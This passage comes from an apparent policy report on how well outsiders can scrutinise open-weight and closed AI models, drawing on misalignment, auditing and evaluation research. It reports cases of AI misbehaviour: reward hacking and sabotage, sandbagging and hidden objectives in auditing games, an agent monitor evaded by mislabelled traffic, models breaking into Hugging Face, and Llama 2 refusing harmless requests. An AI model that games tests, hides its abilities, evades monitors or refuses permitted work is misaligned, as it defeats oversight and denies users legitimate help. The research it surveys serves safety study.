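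About four months after Betley and colleagues published, the Imperial group and OpenAI reached much the same conclusion using different methods on different models. That agreement makes both results more credible. The timing also suggests that downloadable weights let outsiders work on the explanation about as quickly as a well-funded laboratory. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) recommends the open-weight models of Turner and colleagues to anyone who wants to continue the research. Nobody outside the company could do that research in the same depth on GPT-4o.

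### Looking inside released models with Gemma Scope

To repeat OpenAI's analysis, outsiders needed sparse autoencoders for a model they could download. Training a large set of them takes a lot of computing power. Google DeepMind published such a set, Gemma Scope, for its open-weight Gemma 2 models in 2024, and a successor for Gemma 3 in 2025. Independent researchers published smaller sets for Llama and Qwen.

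Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn used all of these in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and compared each with a copy trained on good advice from the same field.

| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 21% | 21% | 27% |
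| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 23% | 24% | 27% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 28% | 17% | 19% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 35% | 25% | 27% |

The table gives the share of misaligned answers after training on harmful advice. None of the copies trained on good advice exceeded 0.5%.

The features that became more active related to sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, much as in GPT-4o. One feature in Gemma 3 closely resembled OpenAI's toxic persona, and strengthening it in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, far more than fine-tuning had. Vetter and colleagues also tried randomly chosen features in three of the models, with almost no effect. Features related to refusing requests and acting as an assistant became less active. OpenAI had reported something similar in GPT-4o in *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* in December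 2025.

Vetter and colleagues then asked where the harmful features come from. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated these features, and the top documents were largely stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on those documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning it on questions and answers that an AI model had written from the same material did. The form of the examples therefore seems to matter as well as their content.

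Their work shows the limits of having only the weights. The million documents stood in for the training data, which the developers had not disclosed. OpenAI's list of features for GPT-4o was about eight times as long as the one for Gemma 3. The Bonn team could examine Gemma so closely partly because Google had paid for the tools as well as the model. When a developer publishes only the weights, outside researchers have more to build before they can start.

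Even so, this kind of research is concentrated on open models. *Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about AI models, extracted automatically from papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the findings that relied on changing something inside a model came from open models. Papers about closed models mostly compared outputs, which makes it harder to tell why a model behaves as it does.

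### Government tests of Chinese models

Some outside scrutiny is simpler and consists of running a model on tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this for the US government. When it examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it ran the weights on Nvidia chips in the cloud rather than sending its questions to DeepSeek. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a set of hard science questions to check that it had set the model up correctly. It concluded that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones. Its earlier test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, had found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

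These evaluations can be quick. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, which sets standards, published the assessment on 17 July. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack, or to jailbreak with clever prompts, than other Chinese open models CAISI had tested.

Later in 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in a simulated multi-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 to step 11, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. The agencies judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once somebody had directed it and given it access to the network. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier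 US models by a wide margin*.

The agencies could have run most of these tests through an API, as people do with closed models. The weights mainly gave them independence from the developers.

University researchers also test open and closed models side by side, and in 2026 the open ones often did worse. *SayDo* (2026) compared six models' answers in chat about what a robot should do with their actions when controlling a simulated robot arm. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash chose the unsafe action in 2% of hazardous tasks in chat and in 80% when it controlled the arm. The rate rose from 12% to 80% for Kimi K3 and from 42% to 90% for Qwen3.8-27B, while the three closed models showed no measurable increase. An earlier study of robots that look after patients, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), covered 72 models. The median open-weight model broke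 the safety rules in 72.8% of cases, compared with 23.7% for the median closed model.

These results don't show that releasing weights makes a model less safe, because open models also tend to be smaller and their developers may spend less on safety training. But the results weaken the claim that openness has already made models safer. They also show that researchers can sometimes make useful findings without special access, since *SayDo* found the gap between talk and action by giving every model the same tasks. None of these tests covered Muse Spark Open, whose weights had been public for only seven weeks by early December.

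### The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard

In April 2025, outsiders found a problem with Meta's claims about Llama 4 Maverick. On the day people first tried the model, it appeared in second place on Arena, then called LMArena. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* reported the ranking, then added a correction that the model in second place was not the one Meta had released. Meta's announcement had credited the score to an "experimental chat version", but this detail was easy to miss.

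On 8 April Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emojis (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025), so Meta had probably tuned this version to please Arena's voters. Arena then tested the public version. By 11 April it ranked 32nd, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Tech Edition, *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*).

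Meta had disclosed the discrepancy, so nobody needed the weights to notice it. The release helped Arena measure how much the tuning had mattered, because Arena could test the same files that everyone else had and be sure it was testing the right model. If Maverick had been available only in Meta's apps, Meta could have replaced it with the experimental version, leaving no other version to compare.

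### Which findings needed the weights

The delays below run from a model's release to the discovery or, where that date isn't known, to publication.

| Finding | Model and access | Delay | Were the weights necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code causes general misalignment | GPT-4o, fine-tuning through an API | About 3 months | No |
| Misalignment appears late in fine-tuning | DeepSeek-V3.1, with copies saved during training | About 9 months | Not strictly, but OpenAI's API did not provide such copies |
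| A feature like GPT-4o's toxic persona | Gemma 3, weights and Google's autoencoders | About 17 months | Yes |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | GLM-5.2, tested by CAISI | 1 month | No |
| The leaderboard model was a different version | Llama 4 Maverick, public statements and answers | Days | No |

In these five cases, outside researchers found what a model does fairly quickly, often without the weights, but took much longer to explain why, and generally needed the weights to do so. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the delays partly reflect when somebody became interested. Still, the pattern makes sense, because anyone can question a new model on the first day, while the tools for looking inside it take months to build. By the time researchers have explained a model's behaviour, its developer may have moved on to the next one, but the explanation is still useful if it also applies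 to later models.

The most direct benefit so far has therefore been to research on how models work in general. Emergent misalignment appears in Gemma and Qwen only after somebody trains them on bad examples, so it isn't a fault in the models as released. Anyone who fine-tunes a model can use the finding, and closed developers can apply what outsiders learn from open models without releasing anything themselves.

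Researchers have also studied how well open models' safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws on this work.

### Researchers study what they can download

A larger number of published findings on open models wouldn't show that they are better understood than closed ones, because researchers choose models partly for their availability. Suppose an open and a closed model each have 100 faults. Outsiders find and publish 30 in the open model and 10 in the closed one. The open model's developer finds another 10 and the closed model's developer another 40, but neither publishes them. The published record would contain three times as many faults for the open model, although people know of more faults in the closed one. That record could also mislead readers into thinking the open model was less safe.

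Paper counts show that researchers' attention is uneven across models, though the counts cover all language-model research, not just safety. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles. Among 2026 papers that used a single family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight one. Recent growth in open-weight use came from Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, while the use of Llama and Mistral fell between 2025 and 2026. So researchers seem to adopt the same releases as other developers, but somewhat later.

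Outside researchers also prefer models that fit on the computers they have. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* identifies the size of the open models in 20,191 papers. Models with 7 billion weights appear in 12,198 of them and models with 8 billion in 8,826. An older survey, in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), covered 184 papers on the internals of open models. In 2019 and 2020, publicly released models were 2.7 times as large as the ones researchers studied, and by 2024 they were 10.3 times as large. A model with 816 billion weights, like Muse Spark Open, may be too expensive for most academics to examine even if its weights are published.

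Researchers still have a good scientific reason to prefer open models, since experiments on them stay repeatable. Of the papers that used closed models from major providers, 1,348 relied entirely on models that had been shut down by June 2026. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can, and to justify using a closed one. This is sensible for an individual study, but if everyone follows the advice, the closed models that most people use will get less independent attention.

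### Whether findings on small open models hold for stronger ones

The uneven attention matters more if small open models behave differently from large closed ones, and the work on emergent misalignment gives mixed evidence on whether they do. Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently in only two of their 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, which were also among the largest. Three others showed it in one of two runs. Misalignment was correlated with size (*r* = 0.67), and more strongly when they used medical data (*r* = 0.90). On this evidence, someone who tested insecure code only on small models could have missed the effect.

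Yet the Bonn team produced it in all four of their models, none of which had more than 27 billion weights. The two teams used different methods. Vetter and colleagues trained their models on harmful advice, which causes more misalignment than insecure code, and tested them with the eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they worked well. Schreiber and Goldstein tested with 240 unfinished sentences and counted only the misalignment beyond what training on secure code had caused. A third comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility among eight open models. Two of the newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, perhaps because developers now train against the problem.

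Other outsiders have questioned how stable the effect is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) mentions an attempt to produce it in open models that found misalignment in well under 1% of answers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), training on a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. The researchers traced much of this to a difference in answer length in their training data, and after correcting it, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the model. OpenAI had reported that 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign GPT-4o. That result may not have the same flaw, but outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o's internals to check.

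So the effect is real, but a rate measured on one open model doesn't reliably predict the rate on another. Model families also differ in other ways. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss models to cheat on programming tests. After training, the gpt-oss models used new ways of cheating more often whether or not they were asked to cheat, while the Qwen models did so only when asked.

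There is less evidence about the strongest closed models. GPT-4.1 was more susceptible than GPT-4o, which fits the idea that more capable models generalise more. A related effect occurs without any training when a prompt contains examples of harmful answers for the model to continue. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro then gave misaligned answers to other questions 40.6% of the time, though in a small trial. Grok 4.1 did so about 12% of the time and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 at most 6%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 never did. The differences don't match which models are open or, in any obvious way, which are more capable, so how each developer trains its models probably matters more.

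Findings from closed models don't always carry over to open ones either. In 2025 Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK's AI Security Institute. They used gpt-oss and Olmo, a fully open model family, on public programming problems. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, their models learned to cheat reliably, but the broader misalignment was much less consistent than in Anthropic's experiment. Both the models and the tasks differed from Anthropic's, and outsiders can't tell which difference mattered without access to Anthropic's versions of both.

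Outsiders can't settle the question by repeating the original experiment on the newest closed models, because companies don't offer fine-tuning for all of them. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the largest OpenAI model the public could fine-tune was still GPT-4.1, which was more than a year old.

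## Whether closed models can get the same scrutiny

Supporters of open weights say outsiders who can download a model find its faults sooner than a closed team would. No published study seems to have measured this for AI models. A direct test would follow comparable open and closed models from release, record when somebody first found each fault, and compare the delays. Individual discoveries such as emergent misalignment can't show that outsiders are faster, because nobody knows how long the developer's own staff would have taken.

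The closest figures come from ordinary software. Schryen calculated how often new vulnerabilities were published in each of the 17 programs he studied. Firefox 2, which is open, and Internet Explorer 7, which is closed, came out within a week of each other in October 2006. By January 2009, a new vulnerability had been published every 5 days on average for Firefox and every 13 for Internet Explorer. The open email program also had a shorter interval than the closed one, at 14 days against 121. The two web servers tied at about 41 days, and in office software the closed program had the shorter interval, at 19 days against 63. But a short interval can mean either that people are searching harder or that the program has more vulnerabilities, and Schryen's counts include those that vendors found themselves.

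### Anthropic's auditing exercise

The closest experiment on an AI model tested depth of access more than speed. In 2025 Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that rates a language model's answers during training and may be biased in odd ways. Anthropic trained its model on invented documents describing 52 such biases, including higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so.

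According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts through an API. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to access to samples of the training data.

The exercise supports giving auditors deep access, but it doesn't show that weights have to be public. Anthropic chose the auditors and did not need to release the model. The training data helped the teams most, and most open-weight releases leave it out. No team had the weights without the data, so we don't know how much the weights alone would have helped.

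The test was also small. Even if access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The training data also contained unusually good clues, because some of it described the biases in plain English, whereas the data behind a real fault rarely explains the fault.

Later work on open models makes the value of looking inside less clear. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt Anthropic's model on a Llama with 70 billion weights and published it with its data. They did not repeat the contest between teams. Two unusual ways of prompting that had produced hints from the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts produced almost none from the replica. The researchers found a feature inside the replica that became active when the model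 exploited a bias, but they weren't sure it would have led a team to the answer.

*AuditBench* is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI agent investigates them with different tools before making ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having the model continue many plain-text openings written by a second AI model, without the usual chat format. No tool that read or changed activations did as well, and one cut the success rate to 22.3%.

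The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and skilled people might make better use of activations than it did. The winning tool also needs more control over the prompt than many commercial APIs allow, but a developer could provide that control without giving anyone the weights.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports how many hours its auditors worked. At the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI, one team prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities during tests, and a second team of three or four people tried to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of prompting the models and reading their activations, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two right, which is still worse than chance. Training helped most, because training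 on a single correct example was enough to make a model reveal the abilities it was hiding, but it sometimes improved the honest models too.

These auditors had much of the access that downloading the weights provides, and still did badly. On the evidence so far, having the training data or being able to train the model helps auditors more than reading activations does, and the developer of a closed model can give them either kind of access privately.

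### How closed developers let outsiders in

The US and UK government institutes test some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites these tests, and pilot projects with the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, as examples of unusually deep access. Most independent evaluators use a public API or get brief access before launch, rarely more than a few weeks ahead, and they almost never see training data or model internals. The UK institute and Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), while people who download a model can study it for as long as they like.

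A few evaluators have recently worked inside the companies. In an embedded assessment, a developer gives independent evaluators much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee would have. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe the first two:

- In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. In one case, changing a single setting mislabelled an agent's traffic, so that the monitor ignored it.
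- In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

METR called the mislabelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Publishing Claude's weights would not have exposed it, because the fault was in the company's monitoring, not in the model. The same is true of the containment failures behind that summer's break-ins. Outsiders need access to the company to find faults of this kind, and an open-weight developer that doesn't give them access is no easier to check for such faults than a closed one.

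Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, Amodei on a continuing basis. But few organisations can do this work, and three weeks of one person's time is very little scrutiny compared with the thousands of research papers that use Llama.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the faults they report, can bring in many more people. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on a range of forbidden questions. A group of 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying against an early version of its filters, and none succeeded. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for about a week. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. So a closed developer can attract many outside testers, who can find faults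 quickly. But a bounty directs people to faults that the company already worries about, and participants in this one saw only the model's answers.

Both companies also give free API credits to researchers whose applications they approve. The credits lower research costs but usually don't let researchers study the models in more depth. The idea is old in this field. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) mentions a similar programme for GPT-3.

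In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models through their APIs, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one factual test, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a motive to publicise them, but also a motive to choose tests on which its own models do well. The exchange also required both companies to agree to it.

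### The limits of an API, and the legal risk of using one

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts and read answers. One reason is that an auditor who finds no fault by prompting can't conclude that there is none. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, an auditor who tries 100,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. Someone who can fine-tune the model or examine its activations may be able to search in a more targeted way. Auditors also need documents, because they can't properly check what a company says about its test results without knowing how it tested the model.

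*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) accepts that some audits need deeper access but defends API access as a minimum, because it shows what the system does, works for any kind of model, and carries less risk of leaks. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss. A closed chatbot with hundreds of millions of users therefore gets a kind of scrutiny that an open model with few users does not.

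People who test a closed model also depend on the company's goodwill. Its terms of service may forbid work that safety research requires, such as trying to get harmful answers from the model, and the company can close a researcher's account or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies make two promises. They would not take legal action against good-faith research that follows the established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities (a legal safe harbor), and they would not suspend the accounts of people doing it (a technical safe harbor).

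At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide what counted as good faith, so a researcher could learn only afterwards whether the promise applied. Longpre and his colleagues wanted to end that discretion.

Open weights remove the risk that a developer will suspend a researcher's account, but they only reduce the legal risk. A researcher who breaches a licence such as Llama's can still lose the right to use the model.

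### Structured access and who controls it

Structured access is meant to allow in-depth scrutiny of a model without releasing its weights. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers should let people interact with AI systems at arm's length, preferably through the cloud, because software that runs on a user's own machine is harder to control. The leak of LLaMA's weights the following year illustrated the risk.

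The 2026 proposal by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues is more detailed, and gives evaluators deeper access when the stakes are higher. For a minor update, they might only query the model and receive basic information. For a large jump in capability, they would also see substantial documentation and some internals, such as token probabilities. For the most consequential releases, they would be able to inspect activations, fine-tune the model and see comprehensive information, possibly for more than 20 working days. Some of the technology for this already exists. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* describes free American and European services that let researchers study the internal states of remotely hosted models. Those services host open-weight models, but a closed developer could build one for its own models.

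The main objection is that the developer still decides who examines the model, what they can examine, and what the public hears about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that access depends on developers' discretion. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism, and a company can choose not to invite the people most likely to embarrass it. Researchers at less well-known universities may never get access, a worry that *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* raised about the earlier programmes.

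Control over publication matters just as much. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. A company with such a clause could host several assessments and let the public see only the flattering ones. The paper recommends much stricter terms. Evaluators would keep editorial control and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked, and the evaluators would tell readers whether the removals affected the conclusions. A binding contract with all of these terms would resolve most of the objection, though the developer would still have picked the evaluators.

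### What the European Union has changed

In Europe, a developer may no longer have that choice. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and Article 92 of the Act lets it evaluate the models itself or appoint experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission can demand, including the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and every level of access the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did.

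The Commission selects the experts and must consider any contracts they have had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can challenge an expert's independence but cannot veto the appointment. These detailed rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Its AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, so people who find a fault can now report it to someone other than the developer. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins by their models. *EU 'currently assessing'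 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" in those cases and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could follow in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The break-ins may also fall outside the law, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases may still be covered. Whether they are covered matters for scrutiny because the strongest models are often unreleased.

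Two weaknesses remain even where the law clearly applies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that officials with full access still judge a model partly by the developer's own criteria, including what counts as safe and when to stop testing. The Commission's experts must also keep confidential information secret, so the public may learn little from their work. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, for a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027, includes a discussion question about the grounds on which a company might redact or delay a report. The new powers therefore do more to weaken the objection about who examines closed models than the objection about what gets published.

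### How to measure who finds faults faster

A convincing study would separate two things that usually come together in an open release, deeper access and a larger number of people. Researchers could train a set of models with one hidden fault each, as in *AuditBench*, and assign each model at random to one of four conditions:

| Condition | Who searches | What they can use |
|---|---|---|
| Closed team | Ten specialists employed by the developer | Weights, training data and internal records |
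| Structured access | Ten outside specialists | Weights, on the developer's computers |
| Bounty | Anyone | API |
| Open release | Anyone | Downloaded weights |

Comparing the first and fourth conditions would test the claim. The third and fourth differ only in access to the weights, so comparing them would show what the weights add for a crowd. Comparing the second and fourth would show what the crowd adds, although its members would also be less expert on average. Some faults should appear in ordinary answers and others only with a rare trigger, where the weights should help most. All the searchers should be able to claim the same reward.

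The main result would be the number of days until somebody correctly describes each fault, as judged by a panel that doesn't know which condition a report came from. The researchers should also record person-hours. If a typical member of the public finds faults at a twentieth of a specialist's rate, 200 of them working the same hours would find faults as fast as ten specialists but use 20 times the labour. Faults that nobody finds must stay in the analysis, recorded as undiscovered until at least the end of the study, because dropping them would make a condition that found only the easy ones look better than it was.

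A standard formula gives the size of study required. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one condition finds faults *h* times as fast as another, at the usual 5% significance level, the searchers in those two conditions together must find about this many faults:

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *h*)²

A study would need about 65 faults to detect a doubling of the rate under open release, or about 190 to detect a 50% increase. The formula assumes that the researchers split the faults equally between the two conditions and that finding one fault doesn't help them find another. *AuditBench* produced 56 models, so a study large enough to detect a doubling looks feasible.

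Planted faults may differ from real ones, and a contest with prizes attracts more effort than most releases do, so a second study should use real models. A developer about to launch several models could make them all available by API from the start and randomly choose which get public weights on the first day and which get them six months later. Before each launch, it would give an independent body a sealed, dated list of the faults its staff already knew about, and it would keep adding to the list afterwards.

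The sealed list matters because a company can always claim that it had already found a fault. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of software vulnerabilities, therefore counts a discovery as internal only when there is explicit evidence. It can also use the date when a vendor reserved an identifier for the flaw in the standard catalogue, since the vendor must have known about the flaw by then, but faults in a model's behaviour seldom have such a date.

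Meta may already have some of the records. It kept Muse Spark 1.2 closed for about ten weeks before publishing the weights, so it could compare the faults outsiders reported in those weeks with those reported in the next ten. With only one model, Meta couldn't separate the effect of the release from the effect of time, but the comparison would take almost no work.

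## Whether faults get fixed after release

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. Outside evaluators found that it also encouraged self-harm. Three days later OpenAI began restoring the previous version, and ChatGPT's users got it without having to do anything. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If outsiders had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have recalled the copies people already had.

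Developers of open models do sometimes act on outside reports. After DeepSeek published the weights of V3.1 in August 2025, users complained that it mixed Chinese into English answers and sometimes inserted stray characters. A month later DeepSeek released a corrected version, V3.1-Terminus, and wrote in the model card that it addressed these and other problems users had reported. DeepSeek also moved its own app and API to Terminus, so their users got the fix automatically, as ChatGPT's users had. Everyone else, including independent hosting companies, had to download the new files and switch. DeepSeek took longer than OpenAI, but it had to train a new version, while OpenAI could go back to an earlier one.

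Meta took about nine months to respond to a different complaint. Llama 2 refused many harmless requests, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a running program. Meta wrote in the Llama 3 model card that it had heard this feedback from developers and had changed its fine-tuning, but the fault remained for people who kept using Llama 2.

These were all faults that users wanted fixed, so they are weaker evidence about safeguards that some users are trying to defeat.

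### Telling the developer

In ordinary software, a researcher who finds a security hole usually tells the vendor privately, gives it a few weeks to prepare a fix, and then publishes. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, protects users if most of them have installed the fix by the time attackers read about the hole. It works well for closed models, but with an open model, a newly published jailbreak will still work on every old copy, however long the researcher waits to publish it.

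Researchers also have trouble finding out whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults and concluded that AI was decades behind software. OpenAI ran two of the systems, Anthropic and Google ran one each, and the rest belonged to security organisations and public databases. Many researchers the team spoke to had not heard of OpenAI's or Anthropic's channels. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Most asked only for the model's name, although developers also need to know the version and how the person was using it.

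The AI Incident Database collects cases of harm involving AI systems. AVID's *Database* separates reports, which give evidence of a single occurrence, from vulnerabilities, which describe a recurring kind of failure. A company could check these public records before adopting a model, but neither database can make a developer respond.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a shared form that requires six answers and can send a fault report to several developers and databases at once. Hugging Face is among its partners. The form should help most with jailbreaks that work on many companies' models, since developers show little sign of passing such reports to competitors. Its designers have put off dealing with faults that spread from a model to its derivatives, which matter most for open weights.

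None of the 12 systems was Meta's, but Meta does take reports. Its acceptable use policy for Llama lists separate channels for reporting problems with the model, risky outputs, security bugs and people breaking the rules. Each model page on Hugging Face has a discussion tab, where anyone can describe a fault or propose changes to the files, and a button for reporting the page to Hugging Face staff. A public discussion can warn users quickly, though attackers can read it too.

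### How long old versions last

Many people keep downloading an old version after the developer publishes a better one. The table shows each version's average monthly downloads since its release, based on the totals Lambert and Brand recorded on 23 May 2026.

| Original | Total downloads | Per month | Successor | Total downloads | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 58.7 million | 2.0 million | v0.3 | 31.3 million | 1.3 million |
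| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million | 1.5 million | R1-0528 | 8.8 million | 0.7 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.5 million | 1.0 million | V3-0324 | 5.2 million | 0.4 million |

All three original models have been downloaded far more than their later versions, even after allowing for their earlier release. The totals don't show when the downloads happened, and many of R1's in particular may date from its launch, when it was famous. Some downloads are automatic, but software that keeps downloading an old version may also be running it. Its owner won't get a fix unless somebody changes the model's name in the code.

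People can keep a model in circulation even after its publisher withdraws it. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported finding images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of links to web images that had supplied training data for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They recommended that websites stop distributing models based on that version that lacked added safeguards. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted the main copy from Hugging Face without giving a public reason, but others uploaded it again. According to figures from Longpre and colleagues, two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 together received 3.5% of all downloads of models uploaded over the following year, compared with 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

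A developer can't always reach the people who use compressed or converted copies of an open model. Those users depend on whoever made the copy to do the same for the corrected model. API customers may be able to stay on an old version of a closed model for a time, but the developer can eventually shut it down.

### What happens to safeguards in derivatives

A derivative is a separate set of files, so correcting the parent model does not change it. The derivative's maker would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected parent, assuming they still had the training examples and cared enough to do it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that a safety evaluation therefore covers only the model the developer tested, and that the gap between that model and the ones in use widens with each generation of derivatives.

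Derivatives can also lose safeguards that worked in the parent model, even if nobody intends it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed this in Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning them on popular collections of harmless instructions. Fine-tuning changes many of the weights that produce refusals, and if the new examples contain no refusals, nothing in the training preserves that behavior.

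Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, checked how much this matters in models that people have published. They compared derivatives of two small models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion, with the safety-trained versions from Meta and Alibaba. They used 15 public tests with 12,538 prompts, and kept separate scores for harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, needless refusals and general ability. The first column of figures below gives their averages for eight Llama models, in points, where positive numbers mean improvement.

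| Measure | All eight models | Without Meta's base model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | −4.9 | −3.1 |
| Safe responses to requests for help with cyberattacks | −4.8 | −0.6 |
| Willingness to answer harmless requests | +2.6 | +2.4 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.0 |

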